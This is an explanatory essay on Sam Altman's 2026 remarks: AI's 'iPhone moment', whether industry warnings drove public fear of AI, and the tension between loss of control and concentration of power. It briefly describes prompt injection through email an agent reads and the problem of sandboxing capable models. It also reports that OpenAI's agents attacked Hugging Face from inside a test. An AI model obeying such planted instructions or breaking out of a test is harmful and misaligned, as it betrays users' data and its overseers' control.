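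The two explanations fit together, because a product's design determines how much its users have to change their habits. When GPT-5 began switching to longer reasoning automatically, many more people used reasoning models without changing their habits. The AI Corner goes further in its reading of the interview, concluding that habits change only once the old option disappears. The iPhone is a counterexample, since its buyers could have kept their old phones.

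But a better interface would do little to bring about what Altman had forecast, that firms would leave their software suppliers, because their contracts and approvals would be the same as before. It might help indirectly, by leading employees to press for change. Around 2010 many employees brought their own iPhones to work and pressed IT departments that had standardised on the BlackBerry to support them, though that took years.

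"Product failure" is also fairly comfortable for Altman to admit, because it implies that OpenAI's research has succeeded. He also doesn't spend his time as if design were the main obstacle. He told Senra that most of his effort went into research and computing power, and that he trusted the rest to follow if OpenAI made models smart and plentiful enough. He had described the same priority in an October 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, where he said that when chips were short, OpenAI almost always gave them to research before products.

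### What the models don't know

Senra asked what was holding the newest models back. Altman would not call them smart enough, but he felt more limited "by the amount of useful context AI has on me". Context is the information a model is given when it answers. If a colleague asks Altman, "Can we move Thursday's meeting?", a brilliant model cannot reply sensibly from that sentence alone, but a much weaker one could if it had his calendar and knew that the main guest was flying home on Friday.

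Altman wants an agent that reads the material he has no time to read, such as every thread on OpenAI's internal Slack and every customer complaint about ChatGPT, and then advises him on big decisions. No human adviser can read tens of thousands of pages in seconds and use them accurately. Senra already has a modest version. According to iFeng, he has given his own AI tool his book notes and show transcripts going back to 2018 and uses it every day to prepare episodes. Altman said that was exactly what he wanted.

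Missing context would explain part of what Altman in 2025 called the "capability overhang", the things models can do that people don't use them for. He told a16z that most of the world still thought only about what ChatGPT could do, that Codex users thought those people had no idea what was going on, and that a few scientists thought the same of the Codex users.

It also casts doubt on his claim that all the technological pieces exist. Altman had admitted that models could not yet learn from each mistake, as a good human assistant does. They can reread notes about a user, but that is a weaker substitute. Safe access is also a problem, because an agent that reads all of someone's email will read messages from strangers, and some of those may contain instructions meant to trick it into sending out private files. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) lists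 among his topics the unsolved problem of sandboxing very capable models, which means confining them so that they can affect only what they are supposed to. YOLO mode shows how this becomes a design problem, because frequent requests for permission infuriate users, but an agent that never asks requires a great deal of trust.

### What OpenAI has built so far

On 9 July 2026, six weeks before the episode, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that acts across a person's apps and files, for hours if needed, and produces finished spreadsheets, slides or documents. OpenAI also combined ordinary chat, Work and Codex in one desktop app, which SiliconANGLE says was available even to free users. The desktop version matters most for Altman's purpose because there, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT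 Work agent with GPT-5.6 models*, such agents get access to local files and deeper control of the computer.

This was the merger of ChatGPT and Codex that Altman mentioned to Senra. It gave people one app but left them with many choices inside it. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) complained of "a jumble of new model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers". *GPT-5.6发布后Codex活跃用户日增百万，OpenAI与Anthropic展开算力促销战* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), made a similar criticism. The merger was meant to simplify things, but users now had to choose between Work and Codex, which did overlapping things.

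OpenAI's next step is to merge the Chat and Work tabs, so that a question can turn into a long task within the same conversation. Mangalam (2026), in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*, reported on 2 November that OpenAI planned to start with selected users. 凤凰网's *OpenAI计划合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，Codex仍保持独立* (2026) adds that nothing had been released at that point and that Codex would keep its own entry point. From December, subscribers' work in ChatGPT and Codex counts towards a single usage allowance. OpenAI will also close the previous desktop app, now called ChatGPT Classic, on 30 January 2027, according to Loupia (2026), in *ChatGPT Classic va disparaître au profit de la nouvelle application d'OpenAI*. So at the start of December 2026, OpenAI had agents that could operate a computer, but not yet the single interface Altman wants.

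ChatGPT is gaining access to users' context one service at a time. In October, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), OpenAI added plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar that let ChatGPT read and change a user's appointments. Apple had an easier task with the iPhone because it designed the phone and its software together, while ChatGPT mostly runs on phones and computers that other companies control. Altman told a16z that the iPhone was "extraordinarily vertically integrated", meaning that one company controlled most of its layers, and called it the most incredible product the industry had ever made.

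### The device

That is one reason for OpenAI to make its own hardware. In 2025 it agreed to pay roughly $6.5 billion for io, the company of Jony Ive, the former Apple designer who had led the design of the iPhone. That autumn Altman imagined devices that always sense what is going on around their owner and select what to show and when, instead of bombarding people with notifications as phones do. He added that there was "a long way to go on all that stuff".

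OpenAI's first device will apparently be a speaker. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) reported in February that the company was also developing a lamp and considering glasses. In July, Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026) reported that the speaker had a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, but no screen. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) reported in August that it would be shaped like a doughnut and cost $300 or more.

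In *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, Wallace (2026) thinks the device will compete more with Amazon's speakers than with the iPhone. He is probably right about this first device. With a camera in the kitchen, it could give ChatGPT a lot of context about its owner, but the owner couldn't check a spreadsheet on a speaker. Altman could dictate his replies to it, though he would still want to see some before sending them.

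*OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI still planned to unveil the device in 2026 and sell it in 2027. At the end of November OpenAI was still developing its hardware, with a month left to unveil the device on schedule. Apple had sued in July, alleging that former employees took its secrets to OpenAI. OpenAI countersued on 27 November. MacDailyNews' *OpenAI countersues Apple, alleging trade secret theft and supplier pressure* (2026) describes its claim that Apple pressed at least one shared supplier to stop or alter work for OpenAI. Apple denies the allegations, and the trial is set for July 2027. Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026) describes both sides' claims as plausible but unproven. If OpenAI's claim about suppliers is true, Apple could use its influence over them to delay a rival to the iPhone.

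### The iPhone took years

Altman's analogy leaves out some of the technical progress that made the iPhone possible. The Treo 600, released in 2003, had 32 megabytes of memory, while the cheapest of the first iPhones had 4 gigabytes of storage, more than a hundred times as much. Apple could not have built the iPhone in 2003, however good its ideas, because chips, screens and storage had to improve first. AI agents may likewise need to become more reliable before AI has its iPhone moment.

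The iPhone also spread slowly at first. Apple took 74 days to sell the first million, and cut the price by $200 during that time. By the end of 2007 it had sold about 3.7 million, or roughly one in every 300 mobile phones sold worldwide that year. Buyers could not install other companies' apps until the App Store opened in July 2008. Annual sales then rose quickly, from 11.6 million in Apple's 2008 financial year to 40 million in 2010.

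The Pew Research Center found that 46% of American adults had a smartphone in early 2012 and 56% in May 2013. Smartphones therefore reached half of adults between five and six years after the iPhone's launch, and nearly a decade after Altman's Treo. Many of those phones were not iPhones, because Google's Android system had brought similar ideas to cheaper handsets.

Smartphone adoption was not explosive even in its boom years. Pew put ownership at 35% in May 2011 and 56% in May 2013, which gives a logistic growth rate (k) of about 0.43 a year, assuming that everyone eventually buys a smartphone. The equivalent rate for AI use by American firms has been about 0.5. An iPhone moment might therefore change what people do with AI without speeding up adoption, although a new interface could at least reach existing users in a single update.

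### Did AI already have its iPhone moment?

On 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told his company's annual conference that "we are at the iPhone moment of AI." He said start-ups were racing to build disruptive products and established companies were working out how to respond. Nvidia sells the chips needed to build such products, so Huang had a commercial interest in making this claim. But Altman has said that he expected much the same at the time. Huang meant that AI, like the iPhone, was the start of an industry, and he was largely right about that, even though the established software companies kept most of their customers.

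ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 has an even better claim. OpenAI had been selling developers access to its language models since 2020, and the model behind ChatGPT was not much more advanced than those already available. The product was the main thing that was new, a free website where anyone could type a question and then follow it up. This almost exactly matches Altman's story about the Treo, in which the technology was in place and one product idea was missing. People in the field now use ChatGPT as the yardstick, as Altman did in July when he predicted a similar moment for robots, according to 龙.

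Lovejoy writes in *AI awaiting its iPhone moment, says Altman* that the iPhone turned smartphones "from nerdy pocket computers to mass-market devices". By that standard, ChatGPT's launch was AI's iPhone moment. More than half of working-age Americans were using generative AI within three years, so adoption was faster than the iPhone's.

Altman is asking for a change in how people use their computers. Most people use ChatGPT in a separate window and paste what it writes into the programs they already had. Only about 3% of OpenAI's weekly users gave its agents work to do in September. If an iPhone moment means that people stop operating their computers by hand, AI has clearly not had one. But the iPhone did not meet that standard either. It changed how people find their way, take photographs and pass the time, but twenty years later office workers, including Altman, still answer their email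 much as they did when he had a Treo.

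## Did the industry's warnings make the public afraid of AI?

Altman also blamed the public's mistrust of AI on how his own field talks about it. Windows Central quotes him as saying that many of the people building AI announce that "there's a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" and that they must race ahead "because otherwise those bad guys will do it first", or predict that "50% of the jobs are going to go away in the next year". He said the field had done a poor job of explaining AI's benefits and how to limit its harms, and he mocked a sales pitch that offers people cures and cheap goods but no say.

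Polls mostly don't support Altman's explanation of why the public fears AI. Nearly all of the rise in concern that Pew has measured since 2021 had happened by the summer of 2023, about two years before the forecasts he was paraphrasing. People also object to many things about AI besides the risk of extinction. His explanation is stronger for worries about jobs.

### Where the two figures came from

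Altman named nobody, but Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that many people took him to mean rivals such as Anthropic. Both figures match statements that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in 2025.

At an Axios event in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In 2023 he had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%.

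"Destroy the world" is stronger than Amodei's "really, really badly", but not outrageously so. He was answering a question about p(doom), which Axios explained as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But things could also go really, really badly without destroying the world, for example through an AI-assisted dictatorship or an engineered pandemic that killed millions. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted his answer as including badly misused AI and threats to the systems society depends on.

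Altman changed the jobs forecast much more. In Axios' *A white-collar bloodbath* (28 May 2025), Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Altman dropped the "could", extended the forecast from junior office jobs to all jobs, and shortened the timeframe to a year. The American labour force had about 170 million people in 2025, about 7 million of them unemployed. At 20% unemployment, another 27 million or so would be out of work. Losing half of all jobs would put about 80 million out of work, three times as many.

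Altman inflated the forecast while speaking off the cuff, and he wasn't the only one to do so. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) drops "entry-level" from Amodei's prediction and reports him as saying that AI could wipe out 50% of white-collar jobs. Amodei complains that social media clips also make him sound gloomier than he is. Some people may therefore have been frightened by a stronger warning than the one he gave.

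The line about racing the bad guys fits Altman at least as well as Amodei. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public years later in their lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He was still making the argument ten years later, when he told the comedian Theo Von that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*).

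### Altman's own warnings

Altman was warning people about AI years before Anthropic existed. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he told a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds like a joke, and people have kept bringing it up. Afifi-Sabet (2026) wrote about it eleven years later in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*.

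In January 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". On 30 May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it too. The statement drew more attention than any earlier warning from the industry, and Altman was probably its most famous signatory from a company.

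Unlike Amodei, Altman avoids giving odds. A few weeks before the Senra episode, he said AI probably wouldn't kill everyone but declined to put a number on the risk, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Declining to give a number makes him less quotable, but saying AI "probably" won't kill everyone still offers little reassurance.

Altman has said different things about jobs. In *The Gentle Singularity* he expected "whole classes of jobs going away". According to Free Press Journal, he said in 2026 that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, but in other appearances he kept predicting that entire categories of work would disappear.

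Altman continued to alarm people after August. On 2 September he told an Axios reporter that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Four days later, in a second interview with the same reporter, he said this was the best time in the world to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* commented that neither claim was false and that "OpenAI needs both of them believed".

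Altman himself gave some of the most memorable warnings from AI companies, which may have frightened the public. He may have been including himself when he told Senra that the field had explained itself badly, since he said "we."

### When did people become worried?

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The percentages below come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. The last column lists some things people could have been reacting to.

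| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | (first survey) |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | ChatGPT launched two weeks earlier |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4, the extinction statement |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Open letter from former OpenAI staff about safety |
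| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Amodei's jobs forecast, twelve days earlier |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | Amodei's 25%, his January essay, data-centre protests |

Concern rose by 15 points in all, 14 of them between December 2022 and August 2023. Amodei's jobs forecast made headlines just before the 2025 survey, but Pew found slightly less concern than a year earlier. The latest survey followed the 25% remark and a 38-page essay in which Amodei warned of damage to civilisation, covered in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). Concern was up two points, but a change that small could be chance, because the survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

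Altman's theory is more plausible if it includes the warnings of early 2023. That March, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to talk freely about the dangers, and the extinction statement followed. But in those same months, millions of people first tried ChatGPT and began to wonder what it meant for their work or their children's homework, so a yearly survey can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT itself.

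Pew reported at the time that the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose over those eight months by 16 points among those who had heard a lot about it and by 19 points among those who had heard only a little. If the warnings had caused most of the increase, concern should have risen more among people who had heard a lot, unless the little that the others had heard was the warnings.

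Gallup's surveys with Bentley University fit Altman's theory even less well. In May 2023, 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. A year later, after the extinction statement, the figure had fallen to 31%, and it was 31% again in May 2025.

Attitudes toward AI did worsen after that, especially among the young. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI did more harm than good, up sharply in a year. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* describes the same trend.

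Jobs are the most likely reason. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot (2026). Amodei gave his warning between the two surveys, and the increase is the best evidence for Altman's view. But people starting their careers had reasons to worry apart from Amodei's forecast, because companies were announcing layoffs and some attributed them to AI. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike did so when it cut 500 jobs in 2025, Axios reported.

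### What do people say they dislike?

Much of the anger in 2026 was about data centres, the warehouses full of chips that run AI. In a Gallup poll released in May, seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*). By July, local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums. Residents had blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion.

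People object to data centres for practical reasons, expecting higher power bills, noise and pressure on the water supply. Among those who told Pew they had heard a lot about data centres, 67% thought the centres were mostly bad for household energy costs. President Trump champions the industry, but a Fox News poll found 60% of Republican voters against data centres.

Someone can vote against a data centre because of her electricity bill without ever having heard a warning about AI causing extinction. But only 8% of the opponents live near a data centre, and although a distant one can still raise a bill, most of these people must be going partly by what they have read or heard. So messages do matter, but they are not mainly about extinction, and most don't come from AI companies.

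People had many complaints about AI before data centres became a national issue. In August 2024, 66% of Americans told Pew they were extremely or very concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, and 56% said the same about job losses. In June 2025, half expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to help. Better publicity would not answer most of these complaints, because people can see fake pictures and invented facts for themselves.

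Most of the public seems to have encountered talk of extinction only after Altman complained about it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds. If they first learned this in September, it can't have turned them against AI in 2023. Axios says Americans had soured on AI long before then, over jobs, power bills and data centres.

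### Can a warning frighten people?

Warnings about AI can make people more afraid of it, at least for a while. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described harms it was already causing, or emphasised its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about those immediate harms than about catastrophe.

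So the mechanism Altman has in mind is real. But the researchers surveyed people who had just read a few headlines, so their results are weak evidence about opinions people have held for three years. The fear that increased was also not the one people mention most often when they explain their objections to AI.

Gioino uses the history of airlines to argue that even reassuring talk about safety backfires. She writes that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their adverts, because these might make people think of a crash. In the 1980s Pan Am advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie and killed 270 people, and the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe".

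She thinks Amodei is making Pan Am's mistake. When he talks about risk, engineers, investors and corporate buyers take it as a sign of diligence, while everyone else concludes that AI is dangerous. Anthropic ran a television advert that opened on a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman responded, "i thought this was satire".

The advert does sound like a poor way to calm anyone down. The airline comparison is less convincing. Passengers came to trust airlines because regulators investigated crashes and grounded unsafe planes, and flying became extremely safe, not because airlines kept quiet. That is why an airline can leave safety out of its adverts. AI companies in 2026 had no comparable oversight or safety record to point to.

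### Amodei's answer

Amodei had answered much the same complaint eight days before the Senra episode came out. He was replying to the investor Gavin Baker, who had accused him on the podcast *All-In* of turning the public against AI and so feeding the opposition to data centres, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

On 15 August Amodei wrote on X that the public had a negative view of AI, but that warnings from him or other leaders weren't the main cause. He called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Ordinary people, he wrote in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), have for decades suspected companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He argued that no "glitzy marketing campaign" would change that, because most people now consider the claim that AI will cure cancer deceptive.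 "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. But attitudes toward AI vary between countries in a way that warnings from American executives don't easily explain. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

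But distrust that goes back decades can't by itself explain why concern jumped by 14 points in eight months. People already distrusted tech companies in 2021, when only 37% were mainly concerned about AI. If Amodei's account is right, some event must have set the distrust off. The obvious candidate is the release of ChatGPT, which turned AI from a research subject into something that might affect people personally.

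His remedy may not work either. The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* reports an OpenAI employee's reply that drug companies deliver advances all the time and remain among the least trusted businesses. Gallup found in 2023, less than three years after the first Covid vaccines, that only about one in five Americans had a positive view of the drug industry. The employee expected people to judge AI companies on their prices and lobbying too, and on who ends up with the gains and the power. A cure for cancer would surely improve AI's reputation, but patients who couldn't afford it might not think better of Anthropic.

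Altman's preferred remedy is to talk more about AI's benefits, which he and Amodei have already tried to some extent. Amodei published a long essay on them, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. In June 2025 Altman followed with *The Gentle Singularity*, which *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* interpreted as a deliberate response to Amodei's warning about jobs and to dismal polls. A year later Pew found the public no less concerned. But few people read either essay, so the message may not have reached the public.

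### Should a warning be good for business?

Amodei also defended the warnings on principle, writing that "Honesty is the right thing on the merits", whatever they do to AI's reputation. He added that honesty probably did a company's credibility no harm, since people sense that the risks are real. When he gave his jobs forecast in 2025, he told Axios that he wanted to jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing, so he meant to cause some alarm. He asked those who accused him of hype, "Well, what if they're right?"

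"It seems really scary" is a complaint about how a warning sounds. That isn't a reason to withhold the warning, just as a doctor can't leave out a tumour because the patient will be upset. Altman can reasonably ask that people who give warnings also explain what can be done about the risk. But if he thinks a warning is false or exaggerated, he needs to say so and explain why.

He would find that hard to do with the warnings about catastrophe, because he himself told Senra that losing control of AI was one of the two great risks. Estimates of the odds vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from Hinton's 10–20% to the 99.99% of Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun considers any such figure a wild guess and the danger much smaller than that of nuclear war. There are no past cases from which to calculate the odds. Axios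 explains that researchers can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The public hears it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. That is a good reason to explain what the number means, but people could reasonably find it frightening even then.

The jobs forecast has held up less well so far. By December 2026, eighteen months of Amodei's five-year forecast had passed. Early that year, almost all American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed how many people they employed. Ma reports that Amodei has toned down the warning and now calls AI a multiplier of output. Half of entry-level office jobs could still disappear by 2030. But if the forecast fails, he will have worried many young people needlessly, and they will have some reason to discount his next warning.

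### "Some bad things"

On 26 August, three days after the Senra episode, *Time* published an interview in which Altman was blunter about the backlash. "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," he said, and "People are pretty negative on AI." In February, when an interviewer in India asked about ChatGPT's water use, he had dismissed the claim that it used gallons per question as "completely untrue, totally insane" (Fortune, 2026). He may well have been right about the water, but data centres were still unpopular.

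Altman had personal reasons to take the public mood seriously. Earlier in the year someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, and days later gunfire hit it. Tangermann (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*, writes that the man accused of the firebombing had repeatedly warned that AI would exterminate humankind. One man's case doesn't show what the public thinks, but it suggests that fear of extinction can lead to violence even if most people object to AI for other reasons.

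On 4 October, Politico published an interview in which Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. He would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expected people to do far more good than harm with AI. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. He also rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, calling this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He was contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic, whose spokesperson replied that the rules it proposes would apply only to the most advanced models.

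The reaction to Altman's message was scathing. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, accused him of being willing to sacrifice humanity. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, called the message chilling, and Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) quoted a horrified critic in its headline. None of the three headlines mentioned his exception for the worst risks.

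Altman's request that people accept some misuse of AI is less strange than it was made to sound. No useful technology can be entirely free of misuse, and Americans accept about 40,000 road deaths a year because they want cars. But they also have driving tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance, and most people who face the risk get to drive. A retiree who loses her savings to an AI-written scam may get nothing from AI in return, and Altman was asking her to accept that risk while arguing for lighter regulation.

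Some commentators had already said in August, according to Free Press Journal, that this was the real problem. They said people were rejecting the bargain AI companies offered, however the companies worded it. Altman's October interview fits that view better than his own. He talked about the benefits, as he had urged the whole field to do, but many of his critics still heard that an AI company had decided which harms other people should put up with.

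## What does it mean for people to be "deeply in control of the future"?

When Senra asked which AI risks worried him most, Altman named loss of control and concentration of power. In the first, AI becomes so powerful that people cannot stop it acting against their wishes. In the second, one company, person or AI model gains power over everyone else. According to iFeng, he called both outcomes "anti-human". His answer was that people should "deeply control the future", but he did not say which people, or what they would get to decide.

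In 2025 Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he "used to worry a lot" about AI concentrating power in a few hands, but now expected it to make people in general more capable, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. By April 2026 he had changed his mind again. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies would hold power through superintelligence or people would hold it in a decentralised way. In a July interview he presented stopping "AI authoritarianism" as OpenAI's whole purpose, according to Podcast Alpha (2026).

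### Why the two risks pull against each other

Altman thinks that fear of losing control can lead to concentrated power. He told Senra that some people are so nervous about the danger that they "feel a need to protect the world" and conclude that "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety", as SiliconANGLE quotes him. They would let only a few trusted organisations have the most powerful AI, and those organisations would then have power over everyone else.

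Simple arithmetic shows why they might want to. Suppose anyone who holds a very powerful model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster with it, through malice or carelessness. If three organisations hold it, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.3% a year. If a thousand do, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. But three organisations could quietly agree to dictate terms to the rest of the world, which would be nearly impossible for a thousand.

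The calculation leaves out defence. In an interview published on 29 October 2026, Altman and the Stripe co-founder John Collison discussed serious flaws that AI had just found in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Some had apparently gone unnoticed for 20 years. Altman expected AI to find many more such flaws, and thought people could use the same AI to rebuild routers, operating systems and applications more safely, according to the transcript from Collison's podcast, *Cheeky Pint*. Wide access to the model would therefore help website owners as well as attackers. It would help defenders less against an engineered virus, because a vaccine takes months, while a company can patch software in a day.

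All this concerns people misusing AI, and Altman's trade-off is weaker for loss of control in the strict sense. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, so no restriction on customers would have stopped them. That danger depends more on how many laboratories build such systems, how quickly they build them and how closely they watch them. Concentration could even increase the danger. If banks, hospitals and power companies all relied on one model, a single fault could affect all of them, and nobody would have an equally capable system to check it with.

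Some people at OpenAI also worry about concentrated power more than anything else. Three days before the Senra episode, Dean Ball wrote in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) that it was the largest and most serious risk in the long run. Ball leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own views. He argues that rulers have always needed many people's cooperation, because soldiers had to obey orders and workers had to produce something to tax. If machines can do the fighting and data centres can produce the revenue, a government no longer needs most of its citizens, who could lose their influence even if they still vote.

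Yet Ball also thinks the balance is wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm millions, so he does not conclude that everyone should have everything. He prefers the approach of America's founders, who set powerful institutions against one another so that none could dominate.

### The "terrible sales pitch"

Altman illustrated the danger with a parody. He said some people in the field are in effect offering cures for all disease and very cheap goods "in exchange for people giving up their autonomy", and doing so in the name of safety. A few would have enormous wealth and power, while everyone else would get "a pretty good everything". The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) has the fullest English version, including the imaginary speech that goes with the offer. It begins "dear peasants" and asks them to stop complaining because "we'll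 be better than dictators". Altman called this "a terrible sales pitch".

Altman named nobody. SiliconANGLE wrote that he was "almost certainly" talking about Dario Amodei, and iFeng called it obvious that he meant Anthropic. That is a reasonable guess, since Amodei had published his post about trust and curing cancer eight days earlier. But when Altman repeated the parody to Collison in October, he used it to criticize how all of "our field", which includes OpenAI, sounds to the public. He said people hear that AI may cure cancer someday, but that they will have no job and no say, and will have to live in a surveillance state because AI is so dangerous.

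The parody contains a serious accusation. Someone may reason that AI could kill everyone, that only careful people should therefore have it, and that he is careful. He then concludes that he should have it, which is convenient for him even if he is sincere. Altman made much the same argument in his 2015 email to Elon Musk, and they founded OpenAI that year.

But a convenient conclusion can still be correct. A bank manager who says only trained staff should have keys to the vault gains some power by it, and she is right. A better way to judge Amodei is to look at the powers he has asked for.

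### What Amodei has proposed

Amodei has mostly asked for rules that would bind his own company. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out what he thinks any federal AI law should contain (quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing and audits. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules to pace the most advanced development more generally.

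He wants this law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with American states free to go further in most areas. He also wants people to be able to sue AI companies. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he writes. Anthropic has said it will voluntarily admit evaluators from several organisations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

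This would give legislators, courts and outside inspectors more power over Anthropic, so very little of it resembles "we'll make all the decisions". In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei even listed AI companies among the groups that might use AI to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

Amodei's older essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), comes closer to the bargain Altman mocked. It favoured a strategy in which a coalition of democracies takes a clear lead in AI, gains military superiority from it, and then shares AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. A country outside the coalition might well see this as an offer of medicine in exchange for obedience. But Altman had proposed something similar three months before the essay appeared. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic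 AI'* (Ma, 2024) describes a newspaper article in which he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and wanted democratic AI to prevail over authoritarian AI.

Altman and Amodei do differ over access. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, and in July it declined to endorse such models. OpenAI released two in 2025, but its best models are closed, so the difference is smaller than Altman's language about liberty suggests. Both companies have also limited access to dangerous abilities to a small group they chose, as they did with Mythos and Astra.

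TechRadar wrongly reported that Altman thinks governments should not regulate AI. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that an international organisation should enable the world to slow frontier development when necessary. Three weeks after the Senra episode, Altman backed "pacing", Amodei's word, and said it would be worth its drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

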